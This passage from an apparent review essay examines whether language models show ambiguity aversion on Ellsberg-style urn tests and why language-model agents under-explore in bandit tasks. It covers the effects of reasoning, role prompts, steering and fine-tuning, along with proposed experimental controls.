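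A small change would turn this into a test of ambiguity. Suppose a model sees a list of 10 red and 10 black draws from an urn, and can either bet on the urn or take a known 0.49 chance of the same prize. If it takes the known chance both when red wins and when black wins, no single prior can explain its choices, as with Ellsberg's urns. Lengthening the list to 50 red and 50 black draws narrows the range of plausible odds, so it should make a model averse to ambiguity more willing to bet on the urn, but not a model that habitually chooses stated odds.

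### Written reasoning and tied options

Tak and colleagues could better isolate the effect of written reasoning, because Qwen3 can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. Their two versions of Olmo 3 also differ in training, so differences between their choices may not come from reasoning alone.

Reasoning made choices under risk more orderly. The researchers tested four conditions that together imply expected utility, and models that reasoned met them more often. One test varied the chance of the better prize in a lottery from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points and checked whether the model switched only once between the lottery and a sure amount. The prompts for two of the four conditions told the model to maximise its winnings, so the results partly measure how well models follow instructions. But Qwen3's lottery choices, described earlier, were orderly even without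 that instruction. Qwen3 also showed little loss aversion when it reasoned.

Yet the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 still strongly preferred the known urn when it reasoned, and so did Olmo's reasoning version. A neutral model values the two bets equally, so better arithmetic gives it no reason to choose one over the other, and these results don't show that the preference survives careful calculation.

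The curve that Tak and colleagues fitted to the lottery choices makes this precise. It is the softmax rule for two options, plus a fixed lean towards one of them. Adapted to the urns, it gives the probability of choosing the known urn as

P(known) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t·D + b))).

D is how many dollars more the known bet is worth to the model, t is how sensitive the model's choice is to each dollar of that difference, and b is a lean towards the known urn that doesn't depend on money. Reasoning raises t. But when a neutral model faces two even urns, D = 0, so t has no effect and only b matters.

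The next table applies the formula to two hypothetical models. The prize is $30, and t is 0.2 without reasoning and 4 with it. One model is neutral but has a habit of choosing the known urn (b = 3). The other has no such habit but values the unknown bet at its worst case, a 0.4 chance of winning.

| Model | Reasoning | Known chance of 0.50 | Known chance of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, with a habit | Off | 95% | 94% |
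| Neutral, with a habit | On | 95% | 5% |
| Averse to ambiguity | Off | 65% | 57% |
| Averse to ambiguity | On | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With even urns and reasoning on, both models choose the known urn almost every time, as in the published result. When the known urn is made slightly worse, their choices differ, and they differ much more clearly with reasoning on than off. A simple experiment would therefore tell the models apart by adding some balls of a third colour to the known urn and switching reasoning on and off. The tester would also have to offer the bet on black, to rule out a pessimistic belief about red.

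The table is also relevant to models that don't reason. Many of them hardly responded to payoffs in the lotteries but still chose the known urn nearly every time. The habit explains this better than ambiguity aversion does, because a model that ignores other differences in value should not respond so consistently to a difference in value between the urns.

Reasoning might preserve the preference in other ways. A model could recognise Ellsberg's puzzle and recall the usual answer, or it could note that the urn might hold no red balls and plan for that case. Its written reasoning might mention either, but the final answer does not always follow from what the model wrote. In one example from Tak and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 had to choose between $20 and $30. It wrote that it could not receive money and would answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

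Models could answer "Indifferent" to that question and to the others in the tests of orderly choice, but not to the urn question. Adding that option to the urn question would be another simple check for ties, although a model might use it to avoid choosing.

### Longer reasoning about unknowable odds

More reasoning may not help when nobody can know the odds. Bogdan (2026) argues in *Free Energy Heuristics* that an agent unsure how reliable its own evidence is should stop after a few strong clues. Each further clue adds information but also commits the agent more firmly to a view of its own reliability that may be wrong. Bogdan proves that, under some assumptions about the agent's uncertainty about reliability, it is best to stop after a finite number of clues.

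Bogdan tested the prediction on seven models, five open ones with 3 to 32 billion parameters and two frontier systems. Each model answered 45 questions five times at each of five lengths of reasoning (none, about 3, 7 or 15 steps, and no limit), giving 7,875 responses. Some questions concerned one-off forecasts, invented scenarios, moral dilemmas or opponents with unknown strategies, while matched control questions had definite answers. He assigned the lengths at random and registered the analysis in advance.

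Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the uncertain questions by an estimated 17.3 percentage points (95% interval: 7.7 to 25.5). The controls showed no such loss. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and larger open models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

Unlike most of the experiments above, this one involves ambiguity, but it measures the quality of answers rather than a preference between known and unknown odds. "Accuracy" on a moral dilemma also depends on what the scoring counts as a good answer. In one of Bogdan's examples, two patients with identical clinical profiles need a single ventilator, and competent people could disagree about how to allocate it.

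This result is a reason to vary the length of reasoning in urn tests, as well as switching it on and off. If long reasoning makes a model's answers less stable, the frequencies with which it chooses the known urn will drift towards 50% and their sum towards 1, which would look like a move towards neutrality. A control with two known urns, one better than the other, would show whether the model had become less reliable.

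### Role prompts

Bini and colleagues added one sentence to the start of their prompts, asking the model to think of itself either as a rational investor who uses expected utility or as a real-world retail investor. On the six questions about preferences, the rational-investor role raised the share of rational answers by an average of 4.3 percentage points across the twelve models, and the retail-investor role lowered it by 3.9. These averages combine the urn question with five about risk, framing and time, so they don't show whether either role changed the preference for the known urn.

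There is also reason to expect the rational-investor instruction to have little effect on that question, because expected utility allows either choice when two bets are tied. A model could follow the instruction perfectly and still take the known urn twice. Using the 49–49–2 urn would rule this out.

The researchers suggest that the roles worked partly through the models' confidence and style of thinking. The rational-investor sentence made models 11.4 points more likely to label their reasoning as analytical, and answers with that label were more often rational. But the models wrote the label after making the choice, so it may only describe the choice or fit the role, and not show what led to the choice.

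More detailed instructions did worse. On three questions about risk, adding a four-step recipe for calculating expected utility did not help. Adding a summary of common human errors, with a warning to avoid them, reduced rational answers by about 29 points. Explaining Ellsberg's paradox in the prompt to discourage the usual answer might encourage it instead, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### Sadness by prompt and by steering

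Tak and colleagues are the only ones who tested whether an induced emotion changes the urn choice. They chose sadness because an earlier human study had found that sad people were less averse to ambiguity. They induced it in two ways:

- *Prompting* told the model to pretend to be a sad person and gave it examples of what such a person might say.
- *Activation steering* left the prompt alone and changed the model's internal state. The researchers used texts labelled by emotion to find a direction in that state that distinguishes sad texts from neutral ones. They then added a fixed amount of that direction at every word, in two layers of the network.

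The sadness prompt modestly raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's preference for the known urn, while steering lowered it, most of all at high stakes. Steering also lowered the preference in Olmo's reasoning version, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 behaved erratically.

The steering result goes in the same direction as the human study, but it may not be a human-like response, because any disturbance would lower a rate near 100%. If a model normally takes the known urn 98% of the time and steering makes 30% of its answers random, the rate falls to 84% without any change in attitude. Tak and colleagues found that stronger steering made choices less orderly in general. In one printed example, the larger Qwen3 lost track of the question when steered towards fear.

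Making the known urn slightly worse would separate these explanations. A model that had become neutral would then mostly choose the unknown urn, while random answers couldn't take the rate of choosing the known urn below 50%. Steering with a random direction of the same strength would also be a useful control. Because these bets paid only on red, the sadness prompt may have made the model more pessimistic about red instead of more averse to unknown odds.

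Prompts affected choices under risk much more than choices about the urns. When prompted to feel fear, the smaller Qwen3 almost never gambled, however good the odds, and when prompted to feel anger, it sometimes took gambles that lost money on average. Steering changed its choices less and left it more responsive to the payoffs. The written reasoning suggests why the prompts had such large effects. The prompted models wrote that the user wanted them to act afraid or angry, then worked out what an afraid or angry person would choose.

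### Training a personality into a model

Developers can also instil a persona by training. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 12,159 pairs of replies to train each of four open models to favour one of two styles from a popular personality questionnaire, "Thinking" (logic and consistency) or "Feeling" (empathy and personal values). They also tried one-sentence prompts asking for each style, with and without the training.

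In the task closest to a choice under ambiguity, the model saw one past reward from machine A and three from machine B, and had one or six choices left. The table shows how often each version chose the machine with fewer observations.

| Model | Unmodified | Trained on Thinking | Trained on Feeling | Unmodified, Thinking prompt | Trained on Feeling, Thinking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.3% | 84.2% | 31.3% | 78.6% | 66.3% |
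| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | 37.8% | 3.4% | 49.4% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.0% | 57.5% | 40.0% | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.0% | 37.5% | 30.6% | 47.6% | 45.1% |

The two trained versions differed significantly in all four models, even though the training data were about personality. Most of the gap in Llama 3.2 3B (84.2% against 31.3%) comes from the Feeling version, which moved much further from the unmodified model than the Thinking version did.

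It is less clear that the gap reflects an attitude to ambiguity. With six choices left, even a neutral agent may try the less familiar machine to learn about it, but with one choice left it can't use what it learns. The percentages combine both cases, and separating them would show how much of the difference comes from exploration. A model may also just pick the machine with the higher average reward so far.

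The machines' labels are another possible cause, because the less familiar machine was labelled A. On a separate set of lotteries, which concern risk, the Thinking versions of all four models chose option A more often than the unmodified models did, and the Feeling versions chose it less often. In Llama 3.2 3B, the shares were 61.7% for Thinking, 41.6% for the unmodified model and 8.6% for Feeling. The same pattern appears in the machine task, so training may have changed a preference for a letter or position. Swapping the labels would test this.

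### Does the attitude belong to the model or to the role?

If a sentence in the prompt can reverse a model's preference, the preference may belong to the character the model is playing. A language model learns to continue text by many kinds of writers, and a prompt selects among them. On this view, without such a sentence the model plays its default character, the helpful assistant that post-training created, and its preference for the known urn reflects what that character would say. The reasoning in which Qwen3 works out how a frightened person would choose fits this view well.

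The other answer is that a preference can depend on circumstances and still belong to the one who has it. The study that Tak and colleagues used found that sad people are less averse to ambiguity, and we still consider that attitude their own. Similarly, the way a model responds to each prompt comes from its weights. Steering can also change a model's choices even when the prompt mentions no role.

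Liu and colleagues favour the second answer, based on tests that combined each trained style with a prompt for the opposite one. In 73.9% of 138 such comparisons, the model stayed on the same side of its unmodified version after the prompt as before it. That figure is on the high side because it includes cases in which nothing changed. The effect of training persisted in 5 of 8 comparisons in the machine task, but in only 3 of 8 in the lotteries.

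Comparing models under the same prompt gives better evidence that training has a lasting effect. With the Thinking prompt, the version of Llama 3.2 3B trained on Feeling chose the less familiar machine 12.3 points less often than the unmodified model. The gap was 13.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 10.3 for the smaller Qwen and 2.5 for the larger one. The prompt changed the models' choices a lot, but versions with different training still chose differently.

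In the machine task, the unmodified models' choices depended more on which model was choosing than on which of the two roles it was given. Replacing the Feeling prompt with the Thinking prompt shifted a model's choices by 10 to 30 percentage points. Under the Feeling prompt alone, the four models ranged from 19.5% to 63.3%, a spread of 44 points.

The same calculation for Ellsberg's urns would need several models, several roles and bets on both colours. It would make sense to attribute the attitude to the role if every model gave similar answers in a given role, and at least partly to the model if each model kept its place relative to the others whatever the role. Either way, to learn how a deployed system will treat unknown odds, a developer has to test it with the prompt it will run with, because the same weights may behave differently under another prompt.

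## Why language-model agents under-explore unknown options

A deployed agent usually makes many choices in a row, so trying an option with unknown odds can give it information as well as a payoff. Researchers study this with the bandit tasks introduced earlier, and they call the options *arms*. Language models often settle on one arm after a few tries, even when another is better. Ambiguity aversion would produce this behaviour, but so would several simpler faults.

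### Regret and two standard methods

The usual score in a bandit task is *regret*, the expected payoff an agent gives up by not choosing the best arm every time. If arm a wins with probability μ_a and the best arm wins with probability μ*, the regret over T rounds is

R_T = T·μ* − E[Σ μ_{a_t}],

where a_t is the agent's choice in round t. With arms that win 60% and 50% of the time, an agent that spends 50 rounds on the worse one has a regret of 5 wins. A *greedy* agent always picks the arm with the best average so far. After an unlucky start it may abandon the best arm for good, and its regret then grows in every later round.

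The *upper confidence bound* algorithm, or UCB, avoids this by adding a bonus for unfamiliarity. It picks the arm with the highest value of

average payoff + c·√(log t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm, and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose that after 10 rounds arm A has won 5 times out of 8 and arm B once out of 2. A has the better average, but with c = 1 the scores are 1.16 for A and 1.57 for B, so UCB picks B. An arm's bonus keeps growing while the agent ignores it, so UCB never abandons an arm permanently. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) cites the classic result that no algorithm can achieve slower growth in the long run.

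*Thompson sampling* instead explores by random sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's chance of winning, draws one value from each, and picks the arm with the highest value. With uniform priors, it would pick B in the example 36% of the time.

Psychologists studying bandits sometimes speak of an *ambiguity bonus*. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) uses the term for the value of the information an arm can provide. The name is misleading here because an agent that is neutral towards ambiguity also values information.

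### A choice with two pulls

Suppose an agent has two pulls and a known arm that wins with probability 0.5. Using the known arm twice gives 1.0 expected wins. The agent's prior for the other arm is uniform. If it tries this arm first, it wins with probability 0.5. A win raises its forecast to 2/3, so it stays. A loss lowers the forecast to 1/3, so it switches to the known arm. The expected total is

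0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.083.

A neutral single-prior agent therefore tries the unknown arm. With only one pull, it would be indifferent between the arms, as it is between Ellsberg's two urns, but a second pull lets it use what it learned from the first.

Now give the agent a pessimistic single prior, the distribution Beta(1,2). This is what someone with a uniform prior would believe after seeing one loss. The unknown arm now wins with probability 1/3. Even a win would raise the forecast only to 1/2, no better than the known arm, and a loss would lower it to 1/4. Trying the unknown arm first gives

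1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.833,

so this agent refuses, with no ambiguity aversion involved.

The pessimist tries the unknown arm only when at least 11 pulls remain, because it then has enough rounds to benefit from a good result. Mild pessimism of this kind is therefore a poor explanation for an agent that ignores an arm for 100 rounds, though stronger pessimism could explain it.

Ambiguity aversion also discourages exploration. Pourbabaee (2021), in *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, analysed an agent with one known arm and one ambiguous arm. The more ambiguity-averse the agent is, the more promising the ambiguous arm has to look before the agent tries it. A reluctance to explore could thus come from either a low forecast of the unknown option's payoff or an aversion to not knowing the odds.

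### GPT-4 under many prompts

The study that began most of this work is by Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a task with five arms, one that won 60% of the time and four that won 40%. Each run lasted 100 rounds. The prompts combined five choices, which gave 32 designs:

- the arms were buttons to press or advertisements to show;
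- the wording was neutral or mentioned the need to balance exploring and exploiting;
- the history was a list of all rounds or a summary with each arm's count and average;
- the model named one arm or gave a probability for each;
- the model answered directly or reasoned first.

They also varied the temperature, and ran GPT-4 on only some of the designs because of the cost. The agents failed in two ways. In a *suffix failure*, the agent never picks the best arm again after some early round. In a *uniform-like failure*, it keeps choosing all the arms about equally often and never uses what it has learned. The table compares four GPT-4 setups with standard algorithms. In the last column, 1 would mean the agent used every arm equally often.

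| Agent | Runs without the best arm in the second half | Rounds on the arm with the best average | Relative use of the least-chosen arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% | 0.28 |
| Greedy | 48% | 100% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with summary | 60% | 99% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, giving probabilities | 0% | 45% | 0.41 |
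| GPT-4, successful prompt | 0% | 69% | 0.33 |

The one successful setup used buttons, the hint about exploring, the summary, a repeated reminder to reason first, and temperature 0. Every other combination of model and prompt failed in one of the two ways, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4.

Each GPT-4 row is based on only 10 runs, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues repeated the successful setup 40 times with 200 rounds each. GPT-4 never chose the best arm in the second half of 3% of runs (about one), compared with 12% (about five) when the full list of rounds replaced the summary. With so few runs affected, the benefit of the summary is uncertain.

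The "successful" setup still had a median reward of only 0.54 after 200 rounds, below the greedy algorithm's 0.60 and UCB's 0.70, on a scale where 0 means always choosing a worse arm and 1 means always choosing the best. The researchers judged it by its low rate of suffix failures because an agent that never returns to the best arm can't recover, however long the run. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in over 60% of 500-round runs, and its reward fell well behind.

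Greedy choice can't fully explain the under-exploration. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 picked the arm with the highest average so far in only about half the rounds, yet it stopped choosing the arm that was actually best as often as the greedy algorithm did. It must often have stayed with an arm whose average was lower than another's.

### Commitment without evidence

An agent that settles early may have found a clear winner, so several later studies made the arms nearly or exactly equal. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) gave the model Mixtral 8x7B two buttons whose payoffs varied with a standard deviation of 10. It soon settled on one of them in most runs, whether the average payoffs were 99 and 101 or both exactly 100. With payoffs this noisy, detecting a difference of 2 points with reasonable confidence takes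 about 200 presses of each button. Settling early does no harm when the averages are equal, but when they differed, the model often settled on the worse button.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reports the same pattern in DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. In 200 runs of 100 rounds, the models chose between planets X and Y, each of which paid off 25% of the time. At temperature 0, they chose the same planet at least 80 times in 90 to 97% of runs. After a round with no payoff, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 9%. The models almost always began with X, which the prompt named first. They had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing.

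To explain these choices, Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model in which each arm's value starts at 0 and moves part of the way towards each new payoff. They concluded that the language models learned slowly and chose almost deterministically. But starting at 0 builds in pessimism about untried arms. One win lifts an arm's value above 0, and later losses shrink it but never bring it back to 0, so that arm always ranks above an untried one. Estimating the starting value from the data would show whether the same pessimism fits the language models' choices.

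The wording of the goal also affects how much a model explores. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 on tasks with three or five arms. One prompt told the models to maximise reward by pulling the arm with the highest chance of success, and the other told them to do so by finding out which arm that was. The second prompt improved exploration significantly, and GPT-4 had the lowest regret. In two-arm tasks, GPT-4 was competitive with UCB and Thompson sampling when the arms' chances of winning differed by 0.4 or more, but it struggled when they differed by 0.2.

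The same four models had to find a reward on a grid of 25 squares. They did well when the prompt gave the reward's location. When the reward was hidden in a random square, they often went back to squares they had already searched, and explicit planning instructions only partly solved this. Whatever an agent's attitude to ambiguity, it has no reason to return to an empty square except to reach another one, so poor memory or planning is a better explanation.

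Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) used two other agents as the arms in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*. Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each had to delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to peer A, which answered correctly 60% of the time, or peer B, which did so 50% of the time. The prompt showed how often the model had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right, and warned that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. In 30 runs per model, all three still tended to give nearly every question to one peer, often the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others, though much less than UCB. The same concentration on one peer also appeared when the peers were equally good.

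Qwen often kept choosing peer A even when A was right only 10% of the time and B was right 50% of the time. Choi and colleagues see this as an overreaction to early results. Another possible cause is a preference for the first option, since peer A came first in every prompt. Swapping the names would test this.

### Written reasoning and newer models

Longer reasoning improves how models use evidence more than how they gather it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured the two skills separately with a game of four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 test presses, the player had to name the biased button. The researchers calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have been right given the player's own test presses. The gap between the best possible score and this ideal reasoner's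 score measured poor testing, and the gap between the ideal reasoner's score and the player's measured poor use of the results.

Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the loss from poor use of results by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from poor testing by only 3.0. Several models with extended reasoning used evidence as well as people or better, but every model chose its tests worse than people did. Test presses earned nothing in this game, so a model had no payoff to protect by avoiding an unfamiliar button. The best strategy was to keep pressing the most likely button, but GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons almost regardless of the results, so poor testing wasn't always a matter of sticking to one button too much.

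Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested more recent models in a simulated laboratory, where a model could use each of 60 noisy measurements on a new candidate or on one it had already measured. On their main task, two simple scripted rules spent 24% and 38% of their measurements on repeats. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 spent 75 to 94%, GPT-6.1 Sol 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 14%. All five ended with a worse candidate than either scripted rule. So not all recent models are too cautious about new options. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite fault and lost value because it often chose a winner it had measured only once.

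Karim and Keon gave the three models that repeated candidates most often a running table of counts and averages, and separately a note on the way good candidates tend to cluster. Neither changed the share of repeats by more than 5 percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced repeats in all three models. On real protein data without the list, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 measured only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates on average. Karim and Keon conclude that the models ran out of new candidates to propose. The list did not show how good each candidate was, so a strong dislike of unknown values should have kept the models from using it.

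### What improves exploration

A model may fail to explore because it doesn't consider exploring or because it can't do the calculations. Choi and colleagues tested these explanations with Qwen in a version of the task where one peer was right 60% of the time and the other 40%. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen ended up relying on the worse peer in 50% of runs. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt cut this to 23%, and supplying the calculated scores cut it to zero. So Qwen could follow an exploration rule but could not reliably calculate the scores it required.

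Rahn and colleagues raised Mixtral's sampling temperature until its answers became unusable, but it still committed to one button. By the later rounds, its written reasoning no longer affected its choice, so varying that reasoning made little difference. Activation steering, which shifts the model's internal states in a chosen direction, worked better. The researchers found the direction by averaging the model's internal states, with more weight on moments when its choice was uncertain. The steered model explored more and expressed more uncertainty in its reasoning.

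A model can make more varied choices without seeking information. *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) describes a check based on how choices depend on uncertainty. UCB responds to the difference in uncertainty between two arms, while Thompson sampling responds to their total uncertainty. A tester could fit both to a steered model's choices to see whether steering made it favour the less familiar arm or merely choose more randomly.

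*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. On a bandit task with 10 arms and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average and the larger two tried 65%. When they answered without reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The smallest model also tended to copy whichever choice appeared most often in its history, even if its rewards were low. The largest mostly avoided this but was still greedy. In another test, 87% of the models' written rationales were correct, but after a correct rationale they still took the greedy action 64% of the time. Reinforcement learning on bandit rewards increased exploration and narrowed the gap between the models' rationales and their actions, though the resulting strategies were still not optimal.

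Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 50-round tasks and tested it on 300-round tasks. Before training, it chose the best of five arms 63% of the time. Training on worked UCB calculations raised this to 81%, the same as UCB, and rewarding the model for matching UCB's choices raised it to 86%. But the model trained by reward never chose the best arm from round 50 onwards in five of 64 runs (7.8%), compared with two of 64 (3.1%) for UCB and none before training.

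The model's written reasoning suggests why this happens. Its formula replaced log t with the logarithm of one plus the number of times it had tried the arm. Under UCB with c = 0.5, an arm the agent has tried twice gets a bonus of 0.54 in round 10 and 0.84 in round 300. Under the learned formula, the bonus stays at 0.37, so the agent may never retry an arm that starts badly. Most of UCB's later choices are greedy, so a model can match nearly all of them without learning to return to neglected arms.

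### Telling the causes apart

A tester can separate most of the candidate causes by offering a known arm beside an unknown one and recording only the first choice. In the table, agents have a uniform prior unless another is stated. The pessimist has the Beta(1,2) prior from the two-pull example. The ambiguity-averse agent considers both that prior and Beta(2,1), which favours success, and judges each option by whichever prior gives it the lower expected payoff. The last two columns allow two pulls, and in the last one the unknown arm pays when it *fails*.

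| Agent | Known 0.52, two pulls | Known 0.60, ten pulls | Known 0.49, unknown pays on success | Known 0.49, unknown pays on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, plans all remaining pulls | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Short horizon, plans two pulls ahead | Unknown | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Greedy, ignores later pulls | Known | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pessimistic single prior | Known | Known | Known | Unknown |
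| Ambiguity-averse | Known | Known | Known | Known |

The bet on failure distinguishes the pessimist from the ambiguity-averse agent. As with Ellsberg's urns, no single prior can justify taking the known 0.49 both times. Extra pulls don't change this, because the agent can still switch to the known arm later. The urn test's precautions against order effects, suspicion and repeated answers apply here too.

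Trouble with counts can't affect a first choice, because there is no history yet. If it affects later rounds, agents should improve when the prompt supplies each arm's count and average. The published evidence is mixed. The only setup that worked for GPT-4 in 2024 included a summary, but the summary alone did not help. A table of results barely changed the number of repeats in Karim and Keon's laboratory. The agents choosing between peers settled on one early even though they could see the counts.

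Greed has more support as an explanation. It accurately describes the Gemma models and the strategies that Qwen learned in training. It fits less well where models stayed with an arm that kept losing. After a single loss, a greedy agent with a uniform prior would estimate the chance of winning at 1/3 for the planet it had tried and 1/2 for the other, so it would switch. The models that chose between planets rarely switched after a single loss. Attachment to the first option or to their own previous choice would explain this better.

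Short horizons have had less direct testing. The *Horizon Task* from psychology tests their effect by giving participants either one or six remaining choices, the same design as the personality experiment described earlier. *CogBench* (2024) includes the task in a set of tests for language models. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) confirmed, using data from 1,392 participants, that the number of remaining choices affects how people explore. The personality experiment can't show whether it also affects how language models explore, because its results combine the two horizons.

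Prior beliefs influence exploration. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three arms fixed payoffs of 75, 50 and 25 and changed only their names. With random strings as names, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite explored about as well as UCB. The researchers then named the worst arm "Highest" and the best "Lowest". On a scale where 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst, Qwen's regret rose from about 0.16 to between 0.71 and 0.90, while Gemini's rose only to between 0.17 and 0.27. Qwen's behaviour may not be irrational, because an agent that trusts the names will expect the other arms to pay even less than "Highest". A single prior that is pessimistic about those arms would produce the same behaviour.

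Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more when all the payoffs were negative. One possible explanation is that the models expect untried arms to pay about 0, so they stay after a gain and leave after a loss. Another is that they could be ambiguity seeking for losses, as people commonly are. Telling the models the range of possible payoffs would help separate these explanations, because it should change their expectations but would leave the odds unknown.

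None of these bandit studies has isolated ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse agent could well settle on the first arm it learns something about, which would fit the early commitment in most of the studies, but greed, pessimism and habit can all have the same result. The language-model experiments described here did not offer a bet on an arm's failure, and in most of them every arm started out equally unknown. A test that offered bets on both an arm's success and its failure would take only 200 answers for 100 repeats of each, because only the first choice counts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues needed about 50,000 queries for GPT-4 alone.
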